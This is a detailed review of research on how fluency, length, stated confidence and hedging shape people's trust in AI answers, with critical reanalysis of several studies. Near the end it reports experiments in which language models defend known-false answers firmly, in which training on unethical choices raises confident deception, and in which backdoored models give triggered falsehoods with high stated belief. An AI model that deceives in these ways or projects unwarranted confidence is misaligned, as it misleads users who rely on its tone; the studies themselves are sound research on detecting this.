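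Suppose awkward prose appears in 60% of a system's wrong outputs and 20% of its correct ones. Finding awkward prose cuts the odds that an output is correct to a third of what they were, and finding none doubles them. Now suppose a better model lowers these rates to 3% and 1%. Awkward prose still cuts the odds to a third, but 97% of wrong outputs contain none, and finding none multiplies the odds by only 1.02. A reader who still doubles the odds when the prose is smooth is relying on what Kamitani and Shirakawa call phantom evidence.

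Readers seem to have little basis for judging whether a chatbot's reply is correct. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot replies about gardening, mathematics and medicine, which came with various indicators of confidence. Correct replies received an average rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, invented false summaries, including one about silk-making under a fictional "Hua Dynasty", and matched them to true summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. When the 81 participants had only the text to judge by, they rated the false summaries 6.28 out of 10 for truth and the true ones 5.78, which is not a significant difference. The researchers call this a "Fluency Trap", in which readers treat polished writing as a sign of truth.

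The comparison is confounded by topic, though, because the true summary in this condition was about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk and matcha tea. In another condition, which added a "Made with AI" banner, the topics were swapped. True summaries about silk and matcha averaged 6.70, and a false one about quantum computing averaged 5.04. If the effects of topic, truth and banner are additive, the four averages imply that people rated true summaries about 0.6 points higher than false ones on the same topic. The standard error is roughly 0.4, so the data are compatible both with no ability to tell true summaries from false ones and with a fair amount. Every summary was well written, so the experiment can't show whether people would have believed a clumsy one less.

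### *Plausibility as Failure*

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the AI's answers became more plausible and fluent.

Researchers gave 23 prompts to 2025 versions of the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. The ten prompts in the first round were about real events, such as the public health problem that affected the 2024 Olympic Games. The seven in the second round were about everyday problems, such as bus passengers' rights after a delay. The six in the third round were deliberately misleading questions about things that don't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education.

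A manager removed the chatbots' names, and three evaluators from the research team judged each answer. In the first two rounds, they scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness and relevance, and explained their scores. In the third, they answered yes-or-no questions about errors and described any they found. Two analysts from the team also judged the answers, then looked for patterns in the evaluators' comments.

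The evidence consists mainly of examples. When asked to plan a trip to see cherry blossom in mid-May, Le Chat recommended three festivals that would already be over and mentioned only at the end that most of the trees would have finished flowering. Evaluators rarely reported such misplaced material. Gemini correctly replied that the UNESCO charter didn't exist but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field, and no evaluator objected. The researchers count this as a missed error, which is debatable because some users would find the list helpful.

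The evaluators also confused the criteria, sometimes treating a question about correctness as one about depth, or a question about understanding as one about natural phrasing. This suggests that good writing may affect judgements of accuracy because people form one overall impression of an answer and base all their scores on it.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because nobody saw the same answer in smooth and clumsy versions, and the answers that impressed evaluators were often also long and full of references. It doesn't establish a correlation either, because the researchers never compared a fluency score with the number of errors evaluators missed. The questions and scoring forms changed in every round, and the evaluators reported an overwhelming workload, so fatigue or harder questions could explain any decline in their performance. The researchers acknowledge that the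 group was small and specialised and that the patterns depend on their own coding of the comments. The study suggests their conclusion, which may well be right, but they did not test it.

### Changing only the writing

A proper test of whether better writing makes false claims more convincing would show people the same claims at the same length in better and worse prose, make some of the claims false, and record which ones people accept. Recent experiments on AI text meet only some of these conditions, so the evidence specific to AI is limited.

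Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, come closest. They had GPT-3.5 polish paragraphs from research papers on language technology. Twenty researchers in the field each compared 20 originals with their polished versions, and preferred the polished versions for clarity (d = 0.38) but hardly at all for trustworthiness (d = 0.10, p = 0.054). Even the small preference on trustworthiness is hard to attribute to the prose alone, because the model often removed references and the definition of trustworthiness included presenting arguments clearly. The paragraphs also contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether polishing hides errors.

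Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested much heavier rewriting. They passed several kinds of text, including short ones about artificial sweeteners, through chains of 100 rewrites by Gemini 3.0 Flash, and readers rated the results as more credible and more polished. Polish is only one of several possible causes of the higher credibility ratings, because the rewriting also moved both cautious and assertive texts towards moderate confidence and left one news article with only about nine of its 26 details.

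Mao and colleagues tested readability against accuracy. They showed 306 people an English text beside a second version, which they said had been translated into Chinese and back. Some people saw a paraphrase that ChatGPT-4 had written to be easy to read, and others saw the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored content it had lost. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale, even though it was harder to read. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings differed by only 0.02 points, although the easy version shared far fewer words with the original.

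The researchers tested the two versions in separate periods, so differences between the groups may have affected the results. Still, if ease alone determined the ratings, the easier version should have received higher ratings both times. With the simple stories, people apparently noticed what was missing and cared about it. With Marcus Aurelius, they may have been unable to tell what the paraphrase had lost, or noticed but thought the easier reading made up for it.

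## Length and verbosity

Making a text smoother usually changes its length too, so it is hard to separate the effect of style from that of length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain its answers to multiple-choice questions. It used a median of 115 words when given no instruction about length, and 34 when told to use as few words as possible. A reader who doesn't know the subject can see that an explanation is longer, but may be unable to tell whether the extra words give further reasons or just restate the first one.

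### Why length persuades

The psychologist Chaiken lists a message's length and number of arguments among the cues people use when they judge it with little thought. These cues rely on the rule of thumb that length implies strength. People may come to treat length as a sign of a good argument if the good arguments they have met were usually longer and more detailed than the bad ones.

*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) tested this rule on 120 psychology students. The students first spent two minutes listing facts about environmental preservation and another two listing things they had done about it. One or two weeks later, they read an interview in which a supposed biology student argued against preservation. His three arguments were either strong, citing sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak,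 citing people such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. Each argument had a long version of about 160 words and a short one of about 75, with essentially the same information. Other students had rated the two versions as similarly strong.

Students who had listed few facts and actions moved further towards the speaker's view when the arguments were long. On a 15-point scale, they averaged about 5.4 after the long versions and 3.9 after the short ones, and length helped weak arguments at least as much as strong ones. Students who had listed many averaged 3.5 after the long versions and 3.4 after the short ones. They responded to the quality of the arguments instead, averaging 4.0 after strong arguments and 2.8 after weak ones.

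The evidence is weak for the "only" in the usual summary, that length persuades only people who know little. Each combination of conditions had between 8 and 14 students, and the direct test of whether length's effect depended on knowledge was not significant (p < 0.17). Students who had listed more also tended to rate the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long, although length did not change their opinions.

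Adding arguments is different from adding words to the same arguments. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested the effect of the number of arguments, using a proposal for a new graduation exam. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, explains that some students expected the exam to start the following year and others in ten years. A larger number of arguments swayed students whom the exam would not affect, whatever the quality of the arguments. Students who might have to take the exam responded to quality, and adding weak arguments made the message less persuasive to them. Petty and Cacioppo built this into the general theory set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, which holds that simple cues matter more when people are less willing or less able to examine the arguments. A person reading an AI explanation may care a great deal about the answer and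 still lack the knowledge to examine the explanation.

Readers of AI text may also take length as a sign of effort, which used to be informative in the job applications that Galdin and Silbert studied. The experiments below don't test whether readers do this.

Long texts also take more work to check. Suppose an explanation contains one false step and the reader has time to check two steps, chosen at random. The reader has a two in three chance of finding the false step if the explanation has three steps, but only a one in six chance if it has twelve. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that people who receive long explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

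### More words, more confidence

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on the length of AI explanations. Of the 301 participants in the United States, 122 saw language models' default explanations and 179 saw explanations that varied in length. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, and the small GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, PaLM 2 50% and the small GPT-4o 63%.

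Each participant saw 40 questions with the AI's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For the 179 people, the explanations came in three lengths, with these median word counts:

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 115 | 64 | 95 |
| Short | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| No reasons | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The researchers crossed these lengths with three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"), making nine versions of each explanation. Each participant saw only one version of a given question, but every version appeared about equally often across participants. The long and short texts therefore defended the same answers, so this tests length much better than comparing whatever long and short texts a model happens to produce.

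People were more confident in the AI's answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after no reasons. The evidence for both differences was strong. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and more than 100 for short explanations against none. Bayes factors do not measure how large the differences were.

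The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference. The AUCs for the models' own internal probabilities were much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

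Length could not have been a useful cue in this experiment. The model chose its answer before writing the explanation, and the researchers' instructions determined the explanation's length, so right and wrong answers had equally long explanations. The experiment shows that people give weight to length even when it is uninformative, though it might carry some information about correctness outside the laboratory.

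The longer texts also had more content, so this result doesn't show that participants were responding to the number of words alone. One question asked what two carts have in common just after one hits the other and sticks to it. The answer is velocity. The "sure" version of GPT-3.5's short explanation justified this answer by falsely stating that velocity is conserved in collisions. The long explanation correctly named momentum as the conserved quantity and added that the carts' different masses rule out two of the other options, so a physicist would have had good reason to prefer it.

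Most participants couldn't use such differences. Those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations also chose their own answers, and they were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the AI was right 39% of the time on the same questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the AI's answers.

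The experiment may also have hidden a small benefit of longer text. The researchers assigned the certainty wording regardless of whether the answer was right, and this wording influenced people's judgements, which added noise at every length. The AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60 among the 122 people who saw default explanations, which did not have this added noise.

### A possible advantage for medium length

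*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less straightforward pattern. In the study, 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology judged 15 explanations by GPT-5. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One question was whether a passage that describes freedom of speech as important in modern society assumes that free speech was not always important to democracy. GPT-5's explanation concludes that it doesn't, since the passage makes no claim about history.

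Eight of the explanations were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact and put an error in the conclusion, so an attentive reader could catch the mistake without knowing anything about the subject. They sorted the 15 texts by word count into short, medium and long thirds. The table gives their estimates of how often people judged correctly, with 95% intervals, and the d' these estimates imply.

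| Explanation | AI wrong | AI right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 0.99 |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) | 0.32 |

If the results are taken at face value, medium-length explanations made people much better at telling right from wrong, not just more suspicious, because accuracy was highest in both columns. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this length gives people enough structure to follow the reasoning without overwhelming them.

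However, the intervals are wide and overlap. If the estimates are independent, the advantage of medium over short texts on wrong answers is about 2.3 times its standard error, and the advantage over long texts is about 1.8 times. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign length at random. Each question had one explanation, at whatever length GPT-5 had written it, and the seven wrong explanations average just over two per length group. If the short group had two especially tricky questions, the results would look much the same. The statistical model allows for differences in question difficulty, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate difficulty from length.

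The length labels are also relative. The texts ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70. PaLM 2's "long" explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had a median of 64 words, which is close to the median here. Neither experiment tested the replies of several hundred words that chatbots often give.

Both sets of results can be right, since one concerns confidence in answers that people mostly couldn't check and the other concerns contradictions they could have caught. But the evidence that length raises confidence is much stronger than the evidence for a best length. It comes from more people and hundreds of questions, and it compares long and short explanations of the same answers.

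### Length in votes between chatbots

Much larger datasets exist on which answers people prefer. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

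Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning. In 2024, the group that ran the site added style to the equation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is the weight that voters give it. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) score 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens score 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescaled the measures so that their weights could be compared, and estimated the weights together with the models' strengths. Lists, headers and bold type have their own terms, which simply add to the total:

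| Style features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If B is stronger by 0.1, A wins 47.5% of votes when their replies have the same length and formatting. If A's reply is instead longer by one unit of the rescaled measure, which is one standard deviation under the usual method, the exponent becomes −0.1 + 0.249, or 0.149, and A wins 53.7% of votes. Between equally strong models, a reply that is one unit longer wins 56.2% of votes, while a reply with one extra unit of lists wins only 50.8%. Formatting seems to matter more when the equation omits length, probably because longer replies contain more formatting.

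In the 2024 ranking, the correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The top models' scores are now close enough for an effect of this size to matter. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, and the model in 15th place had 1,493. On the usual scale for such ratings, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a 7-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of votes. The 2024 weight for one unit of length would equal about 43 points, more than the gap between 1st and 15th place. Voters may weigh length differently now, but a ranking that did not correct for it could easily put the top models in the wrong order. Leaderboard operators now routinely make such corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*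 describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for style, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site added similar terms for two other biases, including a preference for the reply on the left.

These figures don't establish that length itself makes people vote for a reply. LMSYS points out that worked reasoning can make a reply both longer and better. In that case, the weight for length includes some real quality, and correcting for length penalises models for being thorough. Votes also measure which reply people prefer, not whether they believe it. Someone may vote for the longer of two replies because it is more useful, while believing both or neither.

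*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved AI judges' evaluations but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings, so people may need more than a reminder to judge accuracy separately from length.

AI judges also favour longer replies. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model picks the better of two replies. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the model would have chosen if the replies had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena ranking had no length correction at the time, so the AI judge had probably favoured long replies even more than the human voters did.

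Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on human choices may teach them to write long, overly convincing explanations, because people tend to choose longer ones. They did not test this hypothesis.

### When extra length helps

Extra text helps a reader judge an answer if it contains a claim that the reader can check and that would probably fail if the answer were wrong. Suppose an AI is asked whether 391 is a prime number and wrongly says yes. If it adds that primes have fascinated mathematicians since antiquity and that 391 is a well-known example, the explanation is longer but the reader has almost nothing to test. If it instead adds that 391 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 or 19, the reader can try eight divisions. If none of these numbers divided 391, it would be prime, but 17 does, because 17 × 23 = 391. A reader who tries all eight will find the error, but one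 who tries the first three and trusts the rest may end up more confident in the wrong answer than if the AI had given no reasons. A correct explanation needs to say only that 391 is 17 × 23, so the explanation that is easiest to check can also be the shortest.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) shows that it matters a lot whether people can reread the text. In the experiment, 525 paid online workers accepted or rejected answers that a question-answering system had found in Wikipedia. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some received one sentence of evidence from the article and others a whole passage, either on screen or read aloud by a synthetic voice. All of them also learned how confident the system was.

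People who read the passage on screen judged 77.6% of answers correctly, not significantly more than the 74.7% for those who read the single sentence. When people heard the same texts, accuracy was significantly lower with the passage (70.4%) than with the sentence (75.6%). Nearly 65% of those who heard the passage thought it was too long, while more than 85% of those who read it thought the length was right. Listeners have to keep up and remember what they heard, because they can't skip or reread as readers can. Cutting the word count was not enough to solve this. Listeners judged only 71.3% of answers correctly when they heard human-written summaries that packed more information into the length of one sentence.

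The extra text in this experiment was source material, which could contradict the system's answer as well as support it. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. Its evidence stated that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Many people still accepted the wrong answer, apparently because the words "30 teams play in the National League" closely matched the question. González and colleagues attribute 30% to 35% of people's errors to overlaps like this.

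Making evidence easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to evidence in the papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance on its answers did not fall significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Several participants were also short of time and made few edits to the AI's text, so some may have had doubts they had no time to follow up.

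## Expressed confidence

A reader who has no time to check an explanation can still judge it by how confident it sounds, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It usually works among people, because someone who remembers locking the door tends to say so more firmly than someone who is guessing. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a confident statement conveys: how likely the speaker thinks the claim is to be true, and how firmly the speaker would defend it. These normally go together when the speaker is sincere, but a liar may firmly defend a claim they believe is false.

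Speakers who sound certain and turn out to be wrong also lose more credibility than those who hedged, which gives people a reason not to sound surer than they are. Suppose a speaker gains 1 unit of credibility by sounding certain and loses 10 if listeners discover that the claim was false. If listeners discover half of all false claims, sounding certain raises the speaker's expected credibility only when the chance of being wrong is below 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20%. If they discover one false claim in twenty, the expected loss is at most half a unit, so sounding certain raises the speaker's expected credibility whatever the chance of being wrong.

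Readers of AI explanations can't punish overconfidence that they don't know about, although developers can still train a model to express doubt.

### One false sentence in three tones

Linguists call words that weaken a claim hedges and words that strengthen it boosters. The false sentence "Makers paint flight recorders black, so the box is black" contains neither. Adding a few words changes its tone:

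| Tone | Wording |
|---|---|
| Hedged | Makers possibly paint flight recorders black, so the box might be black. |
| Neutral | Makers probably paint flight recorders black, so the box is likely to be black. |
| Certain | Makers definitely paint flight recorders black, so the box is obviously black. |

All three versions give the same reason but make slightly different claims. The hedged version commits the writer to the least, so a careful reader should object to it least and to the certain version most.

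The original sentence also sounds fairly certain, even without a booster, because people often flatly state what they know. "I'm certain the door is locked" can sound less sure than "The door is locked".

### How far readers follow the wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer in a trivia task when different phrases introduced it. These are some of the results:

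| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. If so, the gap between "I'm pretty sure" and "I would answer" is only four responses, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The task simulated an AI system and used no real model answers, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, so people had little besides the phrase to judge by.

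In an experiment with real explanations, people were more confident in the answer at each step up from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". The Bayes factor was above 100 for both steps with all three models, which is stronger evidence than the experiment gave for a difference between long and short explanations.

Some of this effect may come from the reasons given rather than the tone. For the "not sure" versions, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was unsure, which invited it to argue against its own answer. In the problem about two carts that stick together, the short "not sure" explanation suggested that the carts might have different velocities and ended with a different option, which gave readers a reason besides the uncertain tone to doubt the original answer.

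### Matching the wording to the model's own probability

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, so researchers can see how much probability it gives each option in a multiple-choice question. Readers don't normally see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues asked whether people would judge answers better if the wording conveyed the probabilities.

They went back to the ratings they had already collected and kept only those where the wording matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for probabilities up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" from there to 0.75, and "sure" above that. They then measured how well people's confidence matched the AI's accuracy, using the expected calibration error:

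calibration error = Σ (share of ratings in bin) × |average confidence in bin − share of answers correct in bin|

Each bin holds similar confidence ratings. Suppose people give half the answers a 90% chance of being correct, and 60% of those are correct. They give the other half a 50% chance, and 50% of those are correct. The error is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15. The table also gives the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

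| | Model's own probability | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching an explanation's wording to the model's probability made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which longer explanations had failed to do. People didn't need to know more about the subject to improve, because the wording gave them some of the information in that probability.

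The table probably overstates the benefit. Nobody read a whole series of matched explanations, and the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remained. However, they found similar improvements in another experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 reworded their default explanations to sound more or less sure. The rewording left the reasons largely unchanged, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on arguments against the answer.

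Matched wording did not help people choose more correct answers themselves. Someone with no knowledge of physics who is warned that answer A is doubtful still doesn't know whether to pick B, C or D. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up.

### First-person and impersonal doubt

The phrases in these experiments were nearly all in the first person. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that matters. In its preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model.

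When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person doubt works better, because the difference between the two kinds of phrase may not itself be significant.

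*U-Lens* (2026) cites a range of studies in which verbal expressions of uncertainty affected people's trust, reliance, agreement and task performance. These studies support the general finding that such wording matters, but they leave open which form of doubt works best. Steyvers and colleagues' results are consistent with a strong effect of first-person doubt, while Park and colleagues found that impersonal hedges such as "might" and "seems" made little difference. Neither experiment compared the two forms directly. The experiments also differed in what the doubt applied to, which may matter more. "I am not sure that the answer is A" casts doubt on the answer itself, while a "might" in the middle of an argument may concern only one step.

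### Confident wording and unreported errors

Park and colleagues (posted November 2025, revised 2026) ran the most direct test of whether a confident tone hides faults in an explanation. They used 400 everyday situations from MORALISE, a collection that gives each situation an image, a short description and a label for whether the behaviour is morally acceptable. The labels reflect the majority view, so a "correct" verdict is one that agrees with most people.

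GPT-4, now an old model, wrote step-by-step reasoning for each verdict. The researchers combined correct and incorrect verdicts with each of four kinds of reasoning, one without errors and three with a planted flaw (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail), for a total of eight conditions with a target of 100 people in each. GPT-4 also varied the tone by inserting hedges such as "perhaps", neutral markers such as "likely" or boosters such as "without doubt", and was instructed not to change the content. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average, so length can't explain the results.

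Each of the 800 participants, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, read one explanation. According to the 2026 revision, they reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system barely differed between the three groups.

The figures in the 2025 version are a little different:

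| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error, correct verdict | 36.4% | 38.3% | 31.2% |
| Reported an error, incorrect verdict | 61.5% | 62.3% | 52.0% |
| Agreement, correct verdict (1–7) | 5.16 | 5.11 | 4.97 |
| Agreement, incorrect verdict (1–7) | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| Trust, correct verdict (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Trust, incorrect verdict (1–7) | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.76 |

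Confident texts drew the fewest error reports in both versions. The order of hedged and neutral texts differed between versions, so there is little evidence that hedging makes people more alert than neutral wording does. The 2025 paper describes the neutral texts both as the original wording and as texts with words such as "likely" added. If the neutral texts already contained mild hedges, adding stronger ones may not have changed much.

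In Park and colleagues' study, people agreed with correct verdicts slightly less when the tone was confident, and their agreement with incorrect ones hardly changed. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that a confident tone increases reliance. Tone may have little influence on moral judgments because people bring their own views to moral questions.

The fall in error reports is also less certain than it looks. If the three tones had equal numbers of readers, about 267 each, the 6.5-point fall from neutral to confident texts in the revision is about 1.5 times its standard error, and the fall from hedged to confident is about 2.3 times its standard error. In the researchers' own regression, which allows for differences between situations, the confident tone has a coefficient of −0.49, meaning that it multiplies the odds of an error report by about 0.61.

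### Less able to find errors, or less ready to report them?

The tone percentages seem to include both error-free and flawed texts, so they can't show by themselves whether a confident tone lowers people's sensitivity to errors or only makes people less willing to report them.

The paper's other results suggest that its figures for tone are averages over all texts, both flawed and error-free. Participants reported errors in an average of 57.5% of flawed texts and 15.5% of error-free ones. Three quarters of the conditions had flawed texts, so the average over all texts should be 0.75 × 57.5 + 0.25 × 15.5 = 47.0%, which is the figure for the neutral tone. The 2025 figures fit the same explanation. For each kind of verdict, the average over the three tones is close to the average over all four kinds of reasoning and well below the average for flawed reasoning alone.

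Park and colleagues don't give separate detection and false-alarm rates for each tone. The 40.5% for confident texts could therefore have come about in quite different ways, as these calculated examples show:

| | Detections | False alarms | All error reports | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 57.5% | 15.5% | 47.0% | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Confident tone, if only readiness changes | 50.2% | 11.5% | 40.5% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
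| Confident tone, if only sensitivity changes | 46.3% | 23.2% | 40.5% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

If only sensitivity changes, d' nearly halves and false alarms rise. A mixture of the two changes would also fit.

The evidence slightly favours a change in readiness, because the 2025 version reports falls in detection of up to 10 points for individual types of error, while the third row requires an average fall of 11. This is weak evidence, since the two versions differ and the samples are small. The published figures do not fully support the paper's statement that confident tones make people less sensitive to flawed logic.

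Even a change only in readiness to object would be a problem for readers. If a confident writer makes the stronger claim, people should be more ready to object to a flaw, but these participants were less ready. The harm depends on how many explanations contain errors. In the second row, participants missed about 7 more errors per 100 flawed explanations and raised 4 fewer false alarms per 100 sound ones.

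### How certain models sound when they are wrong

The effect of tone matters more if models usually sound certain. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found boosters in 23% to 36% of the texts and hedges in only 4% to 9%. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites similar findings by others, including one in which models asked to state their confidence in their explanations gave an average of 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

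Asad and colleagues studied three newer open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. With each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be true (its reported belief) and how firmly it could defend it if challenged (its commitment). The researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Their instructions asked for either a correct answer, a false one stated plainly, a false one that seemed honest, or a false one with the highest confidence the model could justify.

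For false answers to ethical dilemmas that were meant to seem honest, Qwen reported average ratings of 0.07 for belief and 0.44 for commitment. When Qwen was asked for maximum confidence, belief was 0.05 and commitment rose to 0.85. Commitment rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, while belief changed by no more than 0.035. Some of the rise in commitment may be due to the models following the instruction, since it asked for high confidence.

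When nobody asked the models to sound sure, they were less committed to false answers than to honest ones, and the difference in reported belief was larger. On the same dilemmas, switching from ordinary instructions to a plainly stated falsehood lowered Qwen's commitment by 0.54 and its reported belief by 0.81.

The same was true in two other sets of questions, where nobody asked for a falsehood but the situation gave the model a motive to mislead. A separate AI judge identified the deceptive answers. Under ordinary instructions, Qwen and GLM reported belief 0.22 to 0.49 lower for deceptive answers than for the others, but commitment only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. On one of these sets, low belief ranked a deceptive Qwen answer above a non-deceptive one 88% of the time, compared with 73% for low commitment. Readers who see only how firmly the model defends its answer therefore lack the better sign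 of deception.

Training can widen this gap. The researchers trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which included a confidence rating or an instruction to deceive. On one question set, the share of deceptive answers with high commitment rose from 5% to 40%, while the average belief barely changed.

To test whether commitment matters to people, the researchers showed student volunteers pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt. The volunteers couldn't see the commitment ratings, but in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the higher-rated answer. In a separate test, higher-rated answers also sounded more confident to readers. But when the researchers asked the model about commitment, they told it to consider how coherent and persuasive its answer was, so the higher-rated answers may also have had better arguments. The researchers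 accept that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

Reported belief is only what the model states when asked, and it can be high even when the answer is false. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to give false answers whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their belief in their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 on average. Wording that expressed this much confidence would have made the false answers more convincing.

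### Claims without qualifiers

Scientific writing often conveys certainty by leaving out qualifications. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" doesn't specify which patients benefited or how many. Linguists call general statements like this generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how 192 lay people and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees judge generics.

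Participants read 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers. Each conclusion had three versions: an unqualified one in the present tense, one in the past tense, and one with "might" or "the study suggests". They saw only one version of each conclusion and rated it on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

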